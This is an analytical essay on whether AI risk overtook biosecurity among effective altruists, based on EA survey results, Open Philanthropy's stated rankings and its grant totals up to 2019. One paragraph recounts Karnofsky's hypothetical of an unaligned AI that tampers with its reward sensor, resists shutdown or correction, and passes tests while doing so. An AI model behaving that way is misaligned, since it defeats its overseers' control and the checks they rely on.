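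Far fewer people put biosecurity first. It again received 4% of the top choices, while AI came third, narrowly behind climate change and further behind global poverty.

People were also moving to AI from other causes before the pandemic. Of the 1,944 respondents who answered a question about their past views, 42% said they used to prioritise a different cause. Among those who had switched from global poverty or animal welfare, AI was the most common new top priority, though most had chosen other causes.

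### Why first choices show a larger gap

Someone who accepted Ord's estimates, 10% for AI and 3.3% for engineered pandemics, might rate AI as the top priority and biosecurity as near-top. If every respondent did so, AI would receive 100% of first choices and biosecurity none, but both would score 100% in a count of top and near-top ratings.

Biosecurity's supporters did mostly rate it near the top. With 4% of respondents rating it top in 2019 and at least 44% rating it top or near-top, roughly ten people put it just below the top for every one who put it first. AI had a different profile. On the 2018 estimate of 19% for top ratings, at most 29% rated it near-top, which is about three near-top ratings for every two top ones. (These are approximations, because Rethink Priorities leaves out people who were unsure about a cause, and their number varies between causes.)

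By 2024 there were clearer figures for both risks:

| Survey | AI top | Biosecurity top | AI top or near-top | Biosecurity top or near-top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 19% (estimate) | 4% | 31–48% | 31–48% |
| 2019 | third most popular | 4% | 44–49% | 44–49% |
| 2024 | 35% | 15% | about 70% | 62% |

In 2024 the ratio was 2.3 for top ratings alone but only 1.1 for top and near-top ratings combined, although the same people answered on the same scale.

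Neither ratio shows how much more important respondents thought AI was. Counting only first choices exaggerates a small but common preference, because a cause that everyone ranks a close second gets no votes. Someone who thinks AI is a hundred times as important can still rate both causes 4 or above, so the combined share can hide a large preference. The safest evidence from the 2019 survey is the order of the average ratings, in which AI is ahead.

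### Engaged members and longtermists

The 2019 survey also asked people how engaged they were with effective altruism, from 1 (had heard of it) to 5 (heavily involved, for instance by working at one of its organisations). About 450 of roughly 2,100 people chose 5. Todd found that 48% of this group favoured a longtermist cause, compared with 43% of everyone who chose 4 or 5. Among those who chose 3, the most popular causes were global poverty (29.8%) and climate change (19.5%).

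More engaged people gave higher ratings to existential risks in general, but the difference was especially large for AI. Jamie E and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, used 2022 data to compare the least and most engaged respondents. AI was one of the four causes whose ratings differed most between the two groups, and biosecurity wasn't. Highly engaged respondents gave AI the highest average rating of any cause. AI's lead over biosecurity was therefore larger among them than in the whole sample.

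This makes the results sensitive to who filled in the survey. In 2019, members of LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing focus on AI, had 2.5 times the odds of giving AI a higher rating, after allowing for other characteristics. People who had come to effective altruism through 80,000 Hours had 1.9 times the odds. In 2020, according to Rethink Priorities, 23% of respondents arrived through 80,000 Hours and 20% through the EA Forum. These groups may have been over-represented, but nobody has a complete list of effective altruists to check against.

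A second question in the 2019 survey makes it possible to separate the longtermists from everyone else, which is more useful for a history of longtermist opinion. Respondents had to choose one broad area from global poverty, animal welfare, the long-term future, building the movement and comparing its causes, or something else. The long-term future came first with 40.8%. Among respondents who had rated AI as a top priority, 85% chose it, compared with only 55% of those who had rated biosecurity as a top priority.

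These percentages show how the AI-to-bio ratio changes when we count only people who chose the long-term future. The number of AI supporters falls to 85% of its original size and the number of biosecurity supporters to 55%, so the ratio rises by a factor of:

0.85 / 0.55 ≈ 1.5

If the ratio of AI to biosecurity first choices in 2019 was still about 4.7, as estimated for 2018, it would have been about 7 among these longtermists. This adjustment is approximate, because biosecurity had only 70 or 80 top ratings. But even if the true share of biosecurity's supporters who would choose the long-term future were 66% instead of 55%, the adjustment would still raise the ratio by a factor of 1.3.

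A likely reason is that biosecurity also appeals to people who care mainly about the present. By 2020 the entry read "Biosecurity and pandemic preparedness", which includes natural outbreaks. Later answers fit this explanation, as Jamie E and Moss found that people who thought the very long-term future was the most important consideration tended to rate AI higher, while the link with biosecurity ratings was much weaker.

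The proportion of longtermists depends heavily on the question asked. In the 2020 survey, 68.5% of respondents agreed with an explicit statement of longtermism. In 2022, only 46% agreed that effects on the very long-term future matter most. The 40.8% who chose the long-term future in 2019 are probably a fairly committed group, since some longtermists would have preferred movement building. AI's lead may have been smaller among people with milder longtermist views.

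### Biosecurity's rise after 2019

If COVID-19 had quickly changed the ranking, the 2020 survey should show it. Its 2,056 respondents answered between 13 November 2020 and 3 January 2021, most of a year into the pandemic. The share who put biosecurity first rose from 4% to 6%. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce a two-point rise in samples of this size, but these figures are rounded, and the actual rise could have been smaller, such as from 4.4% to 5.6%.

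AI still had a higher average rating than biosecurity. Moss and Schmiess report that global poverty was clearly first, with AI and cause prioritisation almost level behind it. Biosecurity was in the next group, with ratings similar to climate change and movement building.

The larger rise in biosecurity's average rating came between the 2020 survey and the next one, in which around 3,000 people rated causes in November and December 2022. Half of respondents now considered biosecurity a near-top priority. AI's rating had also risen, but biosecurity's had nearly caught up.

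Jamie E and Moss compared the two causes using each respondent's pair of ratings. They scored the pair as 1 if the first cause was rated higher, 0.5 if the two were equal and 0 if the first was lower, then averaged the scores. The result for AI and biosecurity was about 0.5, so they were roughly level on this measure, although AI had a slightly higher average rating and far more people named it as the top priority.

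AI's lead in the ratings therefore narrowed after the pandemic began. A change in who took the survey is unlikely to explain this. The share of highly engaged respondents grew from 44% in 2019 to 49% in 2020 and 55% in 2022, and more engaged people favour AI more strongly, so this change alone should have widened its lead. Moss also noted, in reply to a reader, that support for both causes had risen among more and less engaged people alike.

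A smaller survey of about 600 people followed between December 2023 and January 2024. Those who answered its question about resources gave an average of 23.2% to AI and 16% to all other existential risks combined, which include biosecurity. Biosecurity's share was at most 16%, so the AI-to-bio ratio was at least 1.45.

About 1,850 people rated causes in the 2024 survey. AI's average rating had risen again and was level with global poverty's, while biosecurity's had fallen since 2022. AI's lead over biosecurity, which had almost disappeared, was growing again.

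The ratio of AI to biosecurity first choices fell from about 4.7 in 2018 to 2.3 in 2024, which seems to show the opposite trend over the longer period, but respondents had begun to use the top rating more freely. In 2018 and 2019 they were supposed to choose only one top priority, and about one in six of those who chose any picked more than one. In 2024 the percentages giving the top rating to AI, global poverty, animal welfare and biosecurity alone added up to 101%. Someone who put AI first and biosecurity a close second in 2018 might have given both the top rating in 2024 without changing their mind about either.

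## Open Philanthropy's stated priorities, 2014 to 2019

Before 2020, AI generally ranked above biosecurity in 80,000 Hours' comparisons and in surveys of effective altruists. Open Philanthropy is the exception, because its staff wrote in 2014 and early 2015 that they ranked biosecurity first. Its posts are therefore the best evidence for the claim that AI overtook biosecurity.

Open Philanthropy was then still part of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, and it was deciding which global catastrophic risks to work on.

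### Berger's order in June 2014

In June 2014, Alexander Berger, one of the staff working on this decision, published a provisional ranking in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (Berger 2014). He put biosecurity first, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to offset global warming) second and AI third. He said he would pick them in this order if he had to choose that day, and warned that colleagues might disagree.

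He used "global catastrophic risk" for anything bad enough to worsen humanity's very long-term path, from a dramatic slowdown in the growth of living standards to extinction. He thought the chance of extreme harm from his leading candidates might be 1% or more over the next 50 to 100 years, but he gave no separate figures for biosecurity and AI, so we can't calculate a ratio between them.

Berger liked biosecurity because it combined a likely danger with a more speculative one. He believed natural pandemics, especially influenza, were the greatest current threat, and that new biotechnology could create greater risks later. A single programme could work on both. Engineered pandemics were therefore only part of the case for putting biosecurity first, and someone with little interest in the far future could have accepted much of the rest of the case.

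He was much less sure about AI. The investigation was at an earlier stage, and he wasn't confident that AI belonged above some of the risks he had left off the list. Most academic AI researchers seemed unworried by the prospect of powerful autonomous systems, and he was inclined to defer to them. But he hadn't seen a rigorous public assessment that supported their lack of concern, and he thought one might be worth funding even if it concluded that they were right.

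The 2014 order was Berger's own. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, added a note to the post saying that he considered AI more promising than Berger did, "to a fairly substantial degree". He thought the stakes were high enough to justify working on it even with a fairly low chance of making a difference. He guessed that people were neglecting AI risk without a good reason, and if so, he hoped to make it a priority. He didn't say whether he would rank it above biosecurity.

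The order also depended on how Berger measured neglectedness. He reported that the US government spent about $5 billion on biosecurity in 2012, but he knew of only one American foundation working in the field, the Skoll Global Threats Fund. He treated biosecurity as uncrowded because foundations have different incentives from governments and a small charitable programme might influence how a government spends a much larger sum.

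Neglectedness was the main source of AI's lead in 80,000 Hours' 2017 ranking, and 80,000 Hours counted government money when scoring it. On its scale, a field that receives $5 billion a year scores 5.4 points less than one that receives $10 million, which makes an extra dollar 500 times less valuable. This gap disappears if only charitable money counts. Berger knew of no global catastrophic risk, other than nuclear weapons and climate change, that received more than single-digit millions a year from philanthropists. Two organisations could therefore agree about the dangers and total spending, yet rank the risks in opposite orders.

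### What the 2015 ranking measured

In an update in early 2015, Open Philanthropy made biosecurity its top priority among global catastrophic risks. It put AI in a second tier with geoengineering, geomagnetic storms (disturbances from the sun that can damage power grids) and work that addresses several risks at once. It also published a spreadsheet with its reasoning, which included these ratings:

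| Cause | Priority | Level of risk | Opportunities for a funder | Need for a full-time specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1 | High | Relatively strong | Very high |
| AI | 2 | High | Highly uncertain | Low |
| Geoengineering | 2 | Medium-high | Possibly very strong | Medium |
| Geomagnetic storms | 2 | Medium-low | Relatively strong | Very low |
| Nuclear weapons | 3 | Medium-high | Not many left | High |
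| Antibiotic resistance | 5 | Low | Relatively strong | Not applicable |

Open Philanthropy's priorities combined the level of danger with the prospects for useful grants. Only biosecurity and AI had a "High" level of risk, and biosecurity ranked above AI because its prospects for grants were better. Danger alone would hardly explain why Open Philanthropy put AI level with geomagnetic storms and nuclear weapons below them, but danger still counted, since antibiotic resistance came in the fifth tier despite offering relatively strong opportunities.

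Open Philanthropy's description of the second tier supports this reading. The tier was for risks that

- posed a substantial threat of massive disruption to civilisation in the next century,
- probably offered useful work that nobody had yet funded, and
- didn't suit very intensive or full-time investigation at that time, because key questions were still open or there were too few known opportunities.

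The first two conditions also applied to biosecurity, so a risk could be in the second tier without being less dangerous. In September, Karnofsky (2015) confirmed in *Open Philanthropy Project Update* that he and his colleagues hadn't yet decided how to prioritise AI when they wrote the earlier update. They were already convinced that AI was highly important, and their remaining worry was that other funders might already be funding it adequately.

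The first reason Open Philanthropy gave for ranking biosecurity top was that the field suited a specialist. It was hard for a generalist to understand because governments already spent heavily on it and preparations ranged from local to global. It was also hard to compare projects that would soon help against natural outbreaks with those aimed at synthetic pathogens that might not exist for decades. Few people or organisations worked on AI risk, so there seemed to be less for a specialist to do. These were good reasons to hire a biosecurity expert first, but they had little to do with which catastrophe was more likely.

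Some of the wording does suggest that Open Philanthropy saw biological risks as more dangerous than AI. It described biosecurity as the most threatening risk on its list "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence". In the spreadsheet, it called the worst biological scenario, a synthetic pandemic possibly designed to kill as many people as possible, "highly uncertain but quite plausible". It called the worst AI scenario, an extremely powerful agent with misaligned values, "highly uncertain but plausible". If the "quite" was deliberate, Open Philanthropy thought the pandemic somewhat more likely than the AI scenario.

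Even so, Open Philanthropy rated the overall risk the same for both. Its comparison was also about the probability of "a massive global disruption to civilization", which is a lower threshold than extinction. In the 2008 survey, experts rated engineered pandemics more likely than AI to kill a billion people but less likely to kill everyone. Everything in the 2015 post is consistent with those views.

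The 2015 order was therefore a ranking of short-term marginal priority. The organisation aimed to be in the late stages of one "big bet" within six months, either a full-time hire or a grant of at least $5 million. It thought biosecurity was the best place to look for the hire. It thought the two risks were similarly dangerous and wasn't sure which was worse.

### Why AI moved up in 2015

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, held a conference on the subject in January 2015. Open Philanthropy paused its own investigation to wait for the event and sent two representatives. An open letter followed the conference, and Open Philanthropy concluded from it that many people with relevant expertise saw real risks in AI and thought useful research could start right away. The entrepreneur Elon Musk then committed $10 million to such research.

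The conference made AI look more important, but Musk's gift counted against a higher ranking because it made AI look less neglected. Both came before the early-2015 ranking. Open Philanthropy had by then accepted the case for AI's importance, but it kept AI in the second tier because it first wanted to know what Musk's money would leave unfunded.

Musk's $10 million could matter so much because the field was small. The gift was to support a three-year programme, or about $3.3 million a year. If other donors were giving the same amount (a figure invented for illustration), the gift would double the field's funding and roughly halve the value of an extra dollar. The same gift to biosecurity would have made almost no difference to that field's total funding, counting government spending.

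The conference mattered to Karnofsky because it settled an old doubt. He summarised how his views had changed in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), and his longer account is in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had first heard the arguments about AI in 2007 from people who later became part of effective altruism. He found them interesting, but he expected an important danger to have recognised experts, and the experts he could identify weren't endorsing the arguments. He took this as a sign that they knew of strong counterarguments.

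In 2012 Karnofsky published a guess at the main counterargument. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small organisation that had long warned about misaligned AI, assumed that future systems would be agents that pursue goals in the world. Karnofsky thought they might instead be tools that give people information and leave the decisions to them. He and some of his friends in technical fields found this distinction convincing.

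His view began to change after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. Many of their colleagues were uninterested in the danger, or afraid of seeming unserious if they discussed it. Karnofsky had skimmed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it came out in 2014, and would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or dismiss it, but it received a lot of favourable attention. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that aligning AI with human values was a real problem, and Karnofsky saw no AI researcher respond with an argument like his own about tools. He said that this changed his thinking most dramatically, and that the conference changed it further.

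Karnofsky thought the open letter was too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. He was convinced because nobody had produced the strong counterarguments he had been expecting. This removed his main reason for deferring to the silence of experts, which was close to Berger's reason for putting AI third in 2014.

Open Philanthropy took a few more months to work out how much room was left for other donors. It looked closely at the research grants programme Musk was funding, decided there was a strong case for giving it more money, and recommended a grant of about $1.2 million. Karnofsky regretted how long this had taken. He thought his team could have reached the same decision with less work and made more progress in its search for a biosecurity specialist.

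By September 2015 Open Philanthropy had raised the priority of AI. The number of projects on AI risk was growing quickly, and Karnofsky now thought the field might need a full-time specialist too. He began working with a contractor, Daniel Dewey, to investigate the field in more depth. For the next six months, the search for a biosecurity hire and the AI investigation were joint top priorities. Karnofsky mentions AI first in the summary of his post and biosecurity first in the main text, so the order is no evidence of a ranking.

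### The larger bet of 2016

Open Philanthropy ranked AI and biosecurity equally until spring 2016. In *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that AI would be a major priority for the year because it stood out "unusually strongly" on importance, neglectedness and tractability. He listed biosecurity among the "other major focus areas", along with criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, and hoped to recommend at least $10 million in grants for each.

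Open Philanthropy published this plan on 29 April 2016. A week later, Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the organisation was placing a larger "bet" on AI that year than on any other focus area. He measured the bet in senior staff time, which he considered scarcer than money. Dewey would work on AI full-time, and Karnofsky and his colleague Nick Beckstead would each spend significant time on it. Biosecurity would have one full-time programme officer, who had recently accepted the job.

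Staff time is an imperfect measure of priority, because some causes need more of it per dollar granted. Biosecurity had established institutions ready to accept grants, whereas Open Philanthropy knew of few such opportunities in AI and expected to have to help build the field. According to *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* (Karnofsky, 2017), Open Philanthropy recommended almost twice as much money for biosecurity as for AI in 2016.

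But Karnofsky also wrote that he normally preferred causes with plenty of grants ready to make and little demand on staff. AI had few grants ready and needed a lot of staff time, but he chose it anyway because he thought the case for it was strong enough to outweigh the downside. He expected that downside to be considerable, since he and Beckstead would have less time to compare causes and improve the organisation's methods. AI was now ahead on staff time, which the organisation considered its scarcest resource.

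Biosecurity may have dropped in rank partly because Open Philanthropy had achieved its main goal there. Its top priority in early 2015 was to hire a biosecurity specialist, and by April 2016 it had found one. That can explain why the search disappeared from the priorities, even if biosecurity was as important as before, but not why Karnofsky and Beckstead then turned to AI rather than to any of the organisation's other causes.

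### Transformative AI within 20 years

Karnofsky's reasons for the bet began with a forecast about transformative AI, which he defined in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of its arrival within 20 years at 10% or more, and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put it at 1% or more.

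Karnofsky considered two ordinary sources of evidence and found both weak. The first was a survey by Müller and Bostrom, which asked leading AI researchers when there would be a 10% chance that machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, both less than 20 years away. Karnofsky suspected that most respondents had answered off the top of their heads, and that people willing to answer might be unusually enthusiastic about AI. The second source was the trend in computing power. He thought affordable computers might already match the processing power of a human brain, but that this was little help in predicting when anyone would know how to program them.

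He relied more on conversations with three friends who were machine-learning researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With three others, they listed the kinds of reasoning that people could do and AI systems could not. It wasn't clear that the list was very long, or that any problem on it required many breakthroughs or decades of trial and error. Together, the researchers' estimates pointed to a chance of at least 10%.

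Karnofsky chose 20 years because philanthropy often takes that long to produce results, especially when it helps to build a new field. A technology that might arrive within that time was therefore urgent for a funder. If he had thought the chance of arrival in that time was negligible, AI would still have been a focus area, but with a lower priority.

Karnofsky then described two main ways transformative AI could cause a global catastrophe. Someone might misuse it, for instance to speed up the development of another dangerous technology. Or there might be an accident with unaligned AI. His example was a system that tampers with the sensor that reports its reward, then tries to stop anyone from switching it off or changing it back. Such a system might behave well in every test because it would not yet know enough about the world to find this solution.

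Karnofsky did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely, because he expected people to take precautions, but he gave no probability for one. His 10% is for the arrival of transformative AI, which he expected to be good for the world overall, so it is not comparable to Ord's 10% for an existential catastrophe or to anyone's estimate for pandemics.

His biggest doubt had been about tractability. He had once believed that AI would change so much before transformative AI arrived that earlier safety research would probably be irrelevant. The shorter timescale weakened this objection, and his conversations about open technical problems persuaded him that there was useful work to do in any case. He had also asked 35 AI researchers to talk with him, deliberately including likely critics, and 25 did. He met fewer strong sceptics than he expected, although a few prominent researchers whom he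 suspected of being sceptics had declined.

The case for AI had therefore improved on all three criteria since early 2015. AI looked more important because it might arrive sooner, and more tractable because researchers could name problems to work on. It also looked more neglected than it had just after Musk's gift, because Musk was by then putting his time and much of his money into OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale.

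### Pandemics as the exception

Karnofsky also asked whether anything else might change the world as much as AI within the same 20 years. His candidates in the background post included very cheap clean energy, new methods of manufacturing, and worst-case climate change. Two other candidates involved biology. These were a pandemic and progress in understanding and modifying the human body or brain. He did not list synthetic biology separately.

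He thought biomedical progress would probably be slower than progress in AI. Problems in the life sciences often involve a series of difficult steps, some of them slow because of lengthy experiments and regulation. He put the chance at 5% or less that meat grown from stem cells would be competitive with ordinary meat within 20 years, and he gave the same odds for an extremely effective drug against a broad range of cancers. He couldn't point to obstacles in AI that would clearly take as long.

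These obstacles offer less protection against an engineered pandemic, because someone who wants to release a dangerous pathogen doesn't need a regulator's approval or a product that people will buy. So the argument that AI would advance faster than medicine doesn't show that AI was more dangerous than biotechnology.

Karnofsky wrote that most of the developments on his list were not much more likely than transformative AI over the next 20 years, but he called pandemics "the major exception". So in the same month that he made his largest commitment to AI, he thought a world-changing pandemic was more likely than transformative AI. He didn't specify how many people such a pandemic would kill, and he wasn't comparing the chances of an existential catastrophe. But his decision to prioritise AI didn't depend on thinking it was the more likely of the two.

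It depended more on the size of the possible effects. Karnofsky couldn't think of anything else that was as likely to be as transformative in that time and had as large a gap between its best and worst outcomes. Sufficiently advanced AI could also speed up most of the other developments on his list. But he added in a footnote to *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that a few other causes were comparably important, though none were more so. He didn't name them, but biosecurity may well have been one. If so, the two causes were still about equally important, as they had been in early 2015, and AI's advantage came from neglectedness and tractability.

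Karnofsky worried that he was in an "echo chamber" with his closest advisers and the effective altruism movement, which is also a reason not to treat Open Philanthropy's decision as independent evidence. He became more willing to trust effective altruists' arguments about AI as his opinion of them improved, and 80,000 Hours was also giving AI its highest rating that spring.

### The reviews from 2017 to 2019

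Karnofsky had promised to reconsider the allocation of senior staff time after about a year. In his review of 2016, he left it largely unchanged. Dewey would continue to work on AI full-time, while Karnofsky, Beckstead and another colleague, Helen Toner, would each give it part of their time. Despite earlier fears, the organisation hadn't needed to cut or suspend any other top-priority work. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, also described the area as having recently taken up a lot of senior staff time.

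Biosecurity was growing as well. Its programme officer, Jaime Yassif, had started in mid-2016. Her near-term priorities were to assess the risks, manage the dangers of advancing biotechnology, and build up independent policy research and advocacy. These put more emphasis on new technology than Berger's 2014 case, in which influenza was the most pressing threat. In her talk *Open Philanthropy Project Biosecurity Update (2018)*, Zabel welcomed the growing interest among effective altruists but said that there were still few of them in the field.

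After 2017 the stated order becomes harder to follow. *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* (Karnofsky, 2018) lists AI first and biosecurity second among the major focus areas, but its review of the year's grants starts with criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, so the order doesn't seem to be a ranking. By then the organisation was more concerned with how to divide its money between people alive today, animals and global catastrophic risks. AI and biosecurity were both global catastrophic risks, so this division wouldn't settle which of the two ranked higher.

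*Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* (Karnofsky, 2019) again began the list of focus areas with AI and biosecurity. It was published in April 2019, about nine months before the first reports of COVID-19. These lists don't suggest that biosecurity had regained the lead, but they are too weak as evidence to show that AI's lead had grown.

Open Philanthropy's stated marginal priority therefore reversed. It put biosecurity ahead of AI in early 2015, the two level by September, and AI ahead by May 2016, more than three years before the COVID-19 pandemic. It is much less clear that its view of their relative danger changed, since it had thought from the start that AI might be as dangerous as biosecurity risks or more so.

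The people who introduced Karnofsky to AI risk in 2007 were already arguing that it was a particularly important cause for anyone who wanted to prevent existential catastrophes. By his own account, he took years to agree with them. Open Philanthropy's change of mind therefore doesn't show that longtermists in general changed theirs at the same time.

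## Where the money and people went

Open Philanthropy ranked AI above biosecurity in May 2016, but it recommended almost twice as much money for biosecurity as for AI that year. Between 2017 and 2019, it recommended about the same amount for each. The most engaged effective altruists, however, were already far more likely to work on AI than on biosecurity.

### Open Philanthropy's grants from 2015 to 2019

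Open Philanthropy's AI grants grew quickly but very unevenly. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* fits a straight line to the annual totals from 2015 to 2021, in 2020 dollars. The line rises by $9.3 million a year, and the paper's forecasts imply an average of about $31 million a year. The second column below gives the line's value for each year before the pandemic. The actual totals could be much higher or lower.

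| Year | AI grants on the trend line | Large grants and comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $3 million | About $1.2 million for the AI research programme that Elon Musk was also funding |
| 2016 | $12 million | Almost twice as much for biosecurity as for AI, a ratio of just over 0.5 |
| 2017 | $22 million | OpenAI, $30 million over three years; Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, $16 million over three years |
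| 2018 | $31 million | None of the grants discussed here |
| 2019 | $40 million | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, $55 million over five years; Johns Hopkins renewal |

The OpenAI grant alone was larger than the trend value for all AI grants in 2017. Annual totals were usually far from the trend line, which accounts for only 42% of the variation between years. The standard error of its slope implies a typical gap of around $26 million, nearly as much as an average year's grants. Even the upward trend is somewhat uncertain, because a slope this steep would appear about one time in nine if there were no trend.

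The totals fluctuate because Open Philanthropy often pays for several years of work with one large grant. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which covers the funder's grants up to 2024, gives a median AI safety grant of about $257,000 and a mean of $1.67 million. A few very large grants make the mean more than six times the median.

The most important biosecurity recipient was the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) describes as the leading American think tank in the field. The $16 million was for general operating support, so the centre could decide how to use it. Open Philanthropy thought a lack of money and independence had limited the centre's recent influence on policy, and it wanted to provide stable funding for the centre's most valuable projects.

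The two big grants of 2017 each ran for three years. OpenAI received $10 million a year for AI, and Johns Hopkins received $5.3 million a year for biosecurity, so AI received 1.9 times as much. This comparison leaves out many smaller grants.

The next big AI grant launched the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Even the year of this grant is hard to assign. Karnofsky (2020), in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, calls it the largest AI recommendation of 2019, but says Open Philanthropy had already counted it in its review of 2018. AI funding therefore peaks a year earlier when grants are dated by annual review than when they are dated by grant date.

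Shorter periods can be even more misleading. In one stretch of Open Philanthropy's grant list from around spring 2019, the AI entry is a $2.3 million fellowship programme and the biosecurity entry is a $440,525 grant to Altruistic Technology Labs. These two grants alone give an AI-to-bio ratio of 5.3, ten times the ratio for 2016.

### Todd's estimate for 2019

Todd estimated how effective altruists were using their resources in 2019. Because Open Philanthropy's grants were uneven, he averaged its grants to each cause from 2017 to 2019, with minor adjustments. This came to about $260 million a year across all causes.

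He then added donors other than Open Philanthropy. Most of their money went to global health through GiveWell, but he guessed that they also gave $30 million a year to longtermist causes and to building the movement. He reached this figure by roughly adding up donations from the medium-sized donors he knew about, and divided it between causes according to his impressions. He left out anyone who didn't explicitly give as an effective altruist.

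The result was $40 million a year for AI and $41 million for biosecurity, out of $416 million in total. The two were effectively equal, given how much guessing went into the figures. AI's share was about a tenth of the total, and Todd concluded that it wasn't fair to say AI dominated effective altruism.

Toby Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* provides a rough independent check on the AI figure. He estimated that the world spent $10 million to $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*.

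Including 2015 and 2016, the first two years of the grant record, would probably lower the ratio of AI to biosecurity funding slightly. If AI grants in those years were close to the trend line and biosecurity got nearly twice as much each year, the ratio for 2015 to 2019 would be about 0.9.

### How one grant produced parity

A three-year average smooths out some jumps, but it still counts a five-year grant in full if the funder awarded it within those three years. The $55 million CSET grant adds $18.3 million a year to Todd's AI average, and the OpenAI grant adds another $10 million. Together they make up about 70% of his $40 million average.

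The following table recalculates the ratio under different treatments of these grants. It assumes that Todd counted both in full.

| Treatment | AI per year | Biosecurity per year | AI-to-bio ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both grants counted in full | $40 million | $41 million | 0.98 |
| CSET grant spread over five years | $25.3 million | $41 million | 0.62 |
| CSET grant left out | $21.7 million | $41 million | 0.53 |
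| CSET and OpenAI grants left out | $11.7 million | $41 million | 0.28 |

In the second row, only one year of CSET's five-year grant falls between 2017 and 2019, so we count $11 million of the $55 million, or $3.7 million a year. Spreading out the OpenAI and first Johns Hopkins grants doesn't change the amounts we count, because their three-year terms roughly match the period.

The Johns Hopkins renewal should be treated the same way as CSET, since Open Philanthropy awarded it in 2019 to pay for later work. If it was also worth $16 million and all the work came after 2019, biosecurity would still be ahead, but its average would fall by $5.3 million to $35.7 million and the ratio in the second row would rise to 0.71.

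The funding evidence is quite different from the evidence in surveys and rankings. Before the pandemic, Open Philanthropy and its fellow donors funded at least as much biosecurity work as AI work in a typical year, and probably more. Funding for the two fields appears equal only because of a single grant to a new think tank.

A measure of what Open Philanthropy wanted to fund should count the CSET grant in full, because Open Philanthropy chose to commit the $55 million and could have offered it to a biosecurity group instead. Spreading the grant over its term is better for measuring how much work was under way.

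### Where people worked

Todd's figures for people come from the 2019 survey of effective altruists, which asked respondents what problems they worked on. They could choose several, so he scaled the answers to add up to 100%. Among the most engaged respondents, about 18% of the answers were for AI and 4% for biosecurity. He multiplied these shares by the estimated number of highly engaged people in the movement, about 2,360.

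This gave about 430 people for AI and 96 for biosecurity, a ratio of 4.5. Todd later corrected his description of the total, explaining that the roughly 2,300 people included those who would rate their engagement at 4 out of 5, as well as those who would choose 5. He had taken the shares only from those who would choose 5, but when he checked the broader group, its answers were very similar. The correction therefore changes who counts as "highly engaged" but makes little difference to the ratio.

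The biosecurity figure is based on about 18 people, 4% of the roughly 450 survey respondents who rated their engagement at 5. If we treat those 450 as a random sample, the ratio of 4.5 is consistent with a true value between about 2.7 and 7.5. Even 2.7 is far above the ratio for money.

The scaled shares also don't measure full-time jobs, because someone who divided their week between AI and several other causes could tick all of them. This is a bigger problem for causes that attract generalists, and it could inflate the AI count if many people worked on AI only occasionally.

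To combine people with money, Todd supposed that a year of somebody's work was worth $100,000, and warned that this could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A commenter suggested $400,000, because the movement was short of talented people and some of them could have earned very large salaries elsewhere. The choice has a large effect on the combined ratio:

| Value of one year's work | AI, money and work | Biosecurity, money and work | AI-to-bio ratio |
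|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $44 million | $42 million | 1.1 |
| $100,000 | $83 million | $51 million | 1.6 |
| $400,000 | $212 million | $79 million | 2.7 |
| $1 million | $470 million | $137 million | 3.4 |

AI leads in every row because its advantage in people is much larger than biosecurity's $1 million advantage in money. On Todd's assumption, AI had 13% of all resources and biosecurity had 8%. Movement leaders in 2020 wanted 28% for AI and 9% for biosecurity, so biosecurity already had nearly the share they wanted for it, while AI had less than half.

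### Why equal funding need not mean equal priority

A funder with a fixed standard for what to support will pay for every project that meets it, so the supply of good projects limits its spending. If $40 million of AI projects and $41 million of biosecurity projects met the standard, the funder would spend almost the same on both, even if it thought AI was three times as important and would gladly spend three times as much on it.

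Before 2020, biosecurity probably had more institutions ready to accept large grants than AI did. Open Philanthropy's largest AI grant went to creating a new organisation. Todd thought that only global health was already spending at full scale, and that the other causes were still building capacity and working out what to support.

Donors may also have spent little because they were waiting for better opportunities. Money saved for a cause doesn't appear in annual grants. If donors were saving more for AI than for biosecurity, the grants would understate AI's priority, though the same would be true of any other young field.

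According to Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme was in transition for most of 2019, after Andrew Snyder-Beattie took over as programme officer in April. A low biosecurity total for that year could partly reflect the change of staff, since a new programme officer needs time to learn the field and choose grants.

The two fields also used money differently. Todd's estimates come to about $93,000 a year for each highly engaged person working on AI and $427,000 for each one working on biosecurity. Much of the biosecurity money probably paid professionals at established institutions who didn't consider themselves effective altruists, so the grant totals include their funding but the survey doesn't count them. AI safety depended more on people from within the movement. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that biosecurity researchers were four or five times as expensive.

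A funder can get a lot done with money alone when outsiders are available to do the work, but the movement has to supply its own people when they are scarce. Someone who considered the two risks equally serious might therefore give money to biosecurity and work on AI, as might someone who cared mainly about AI.

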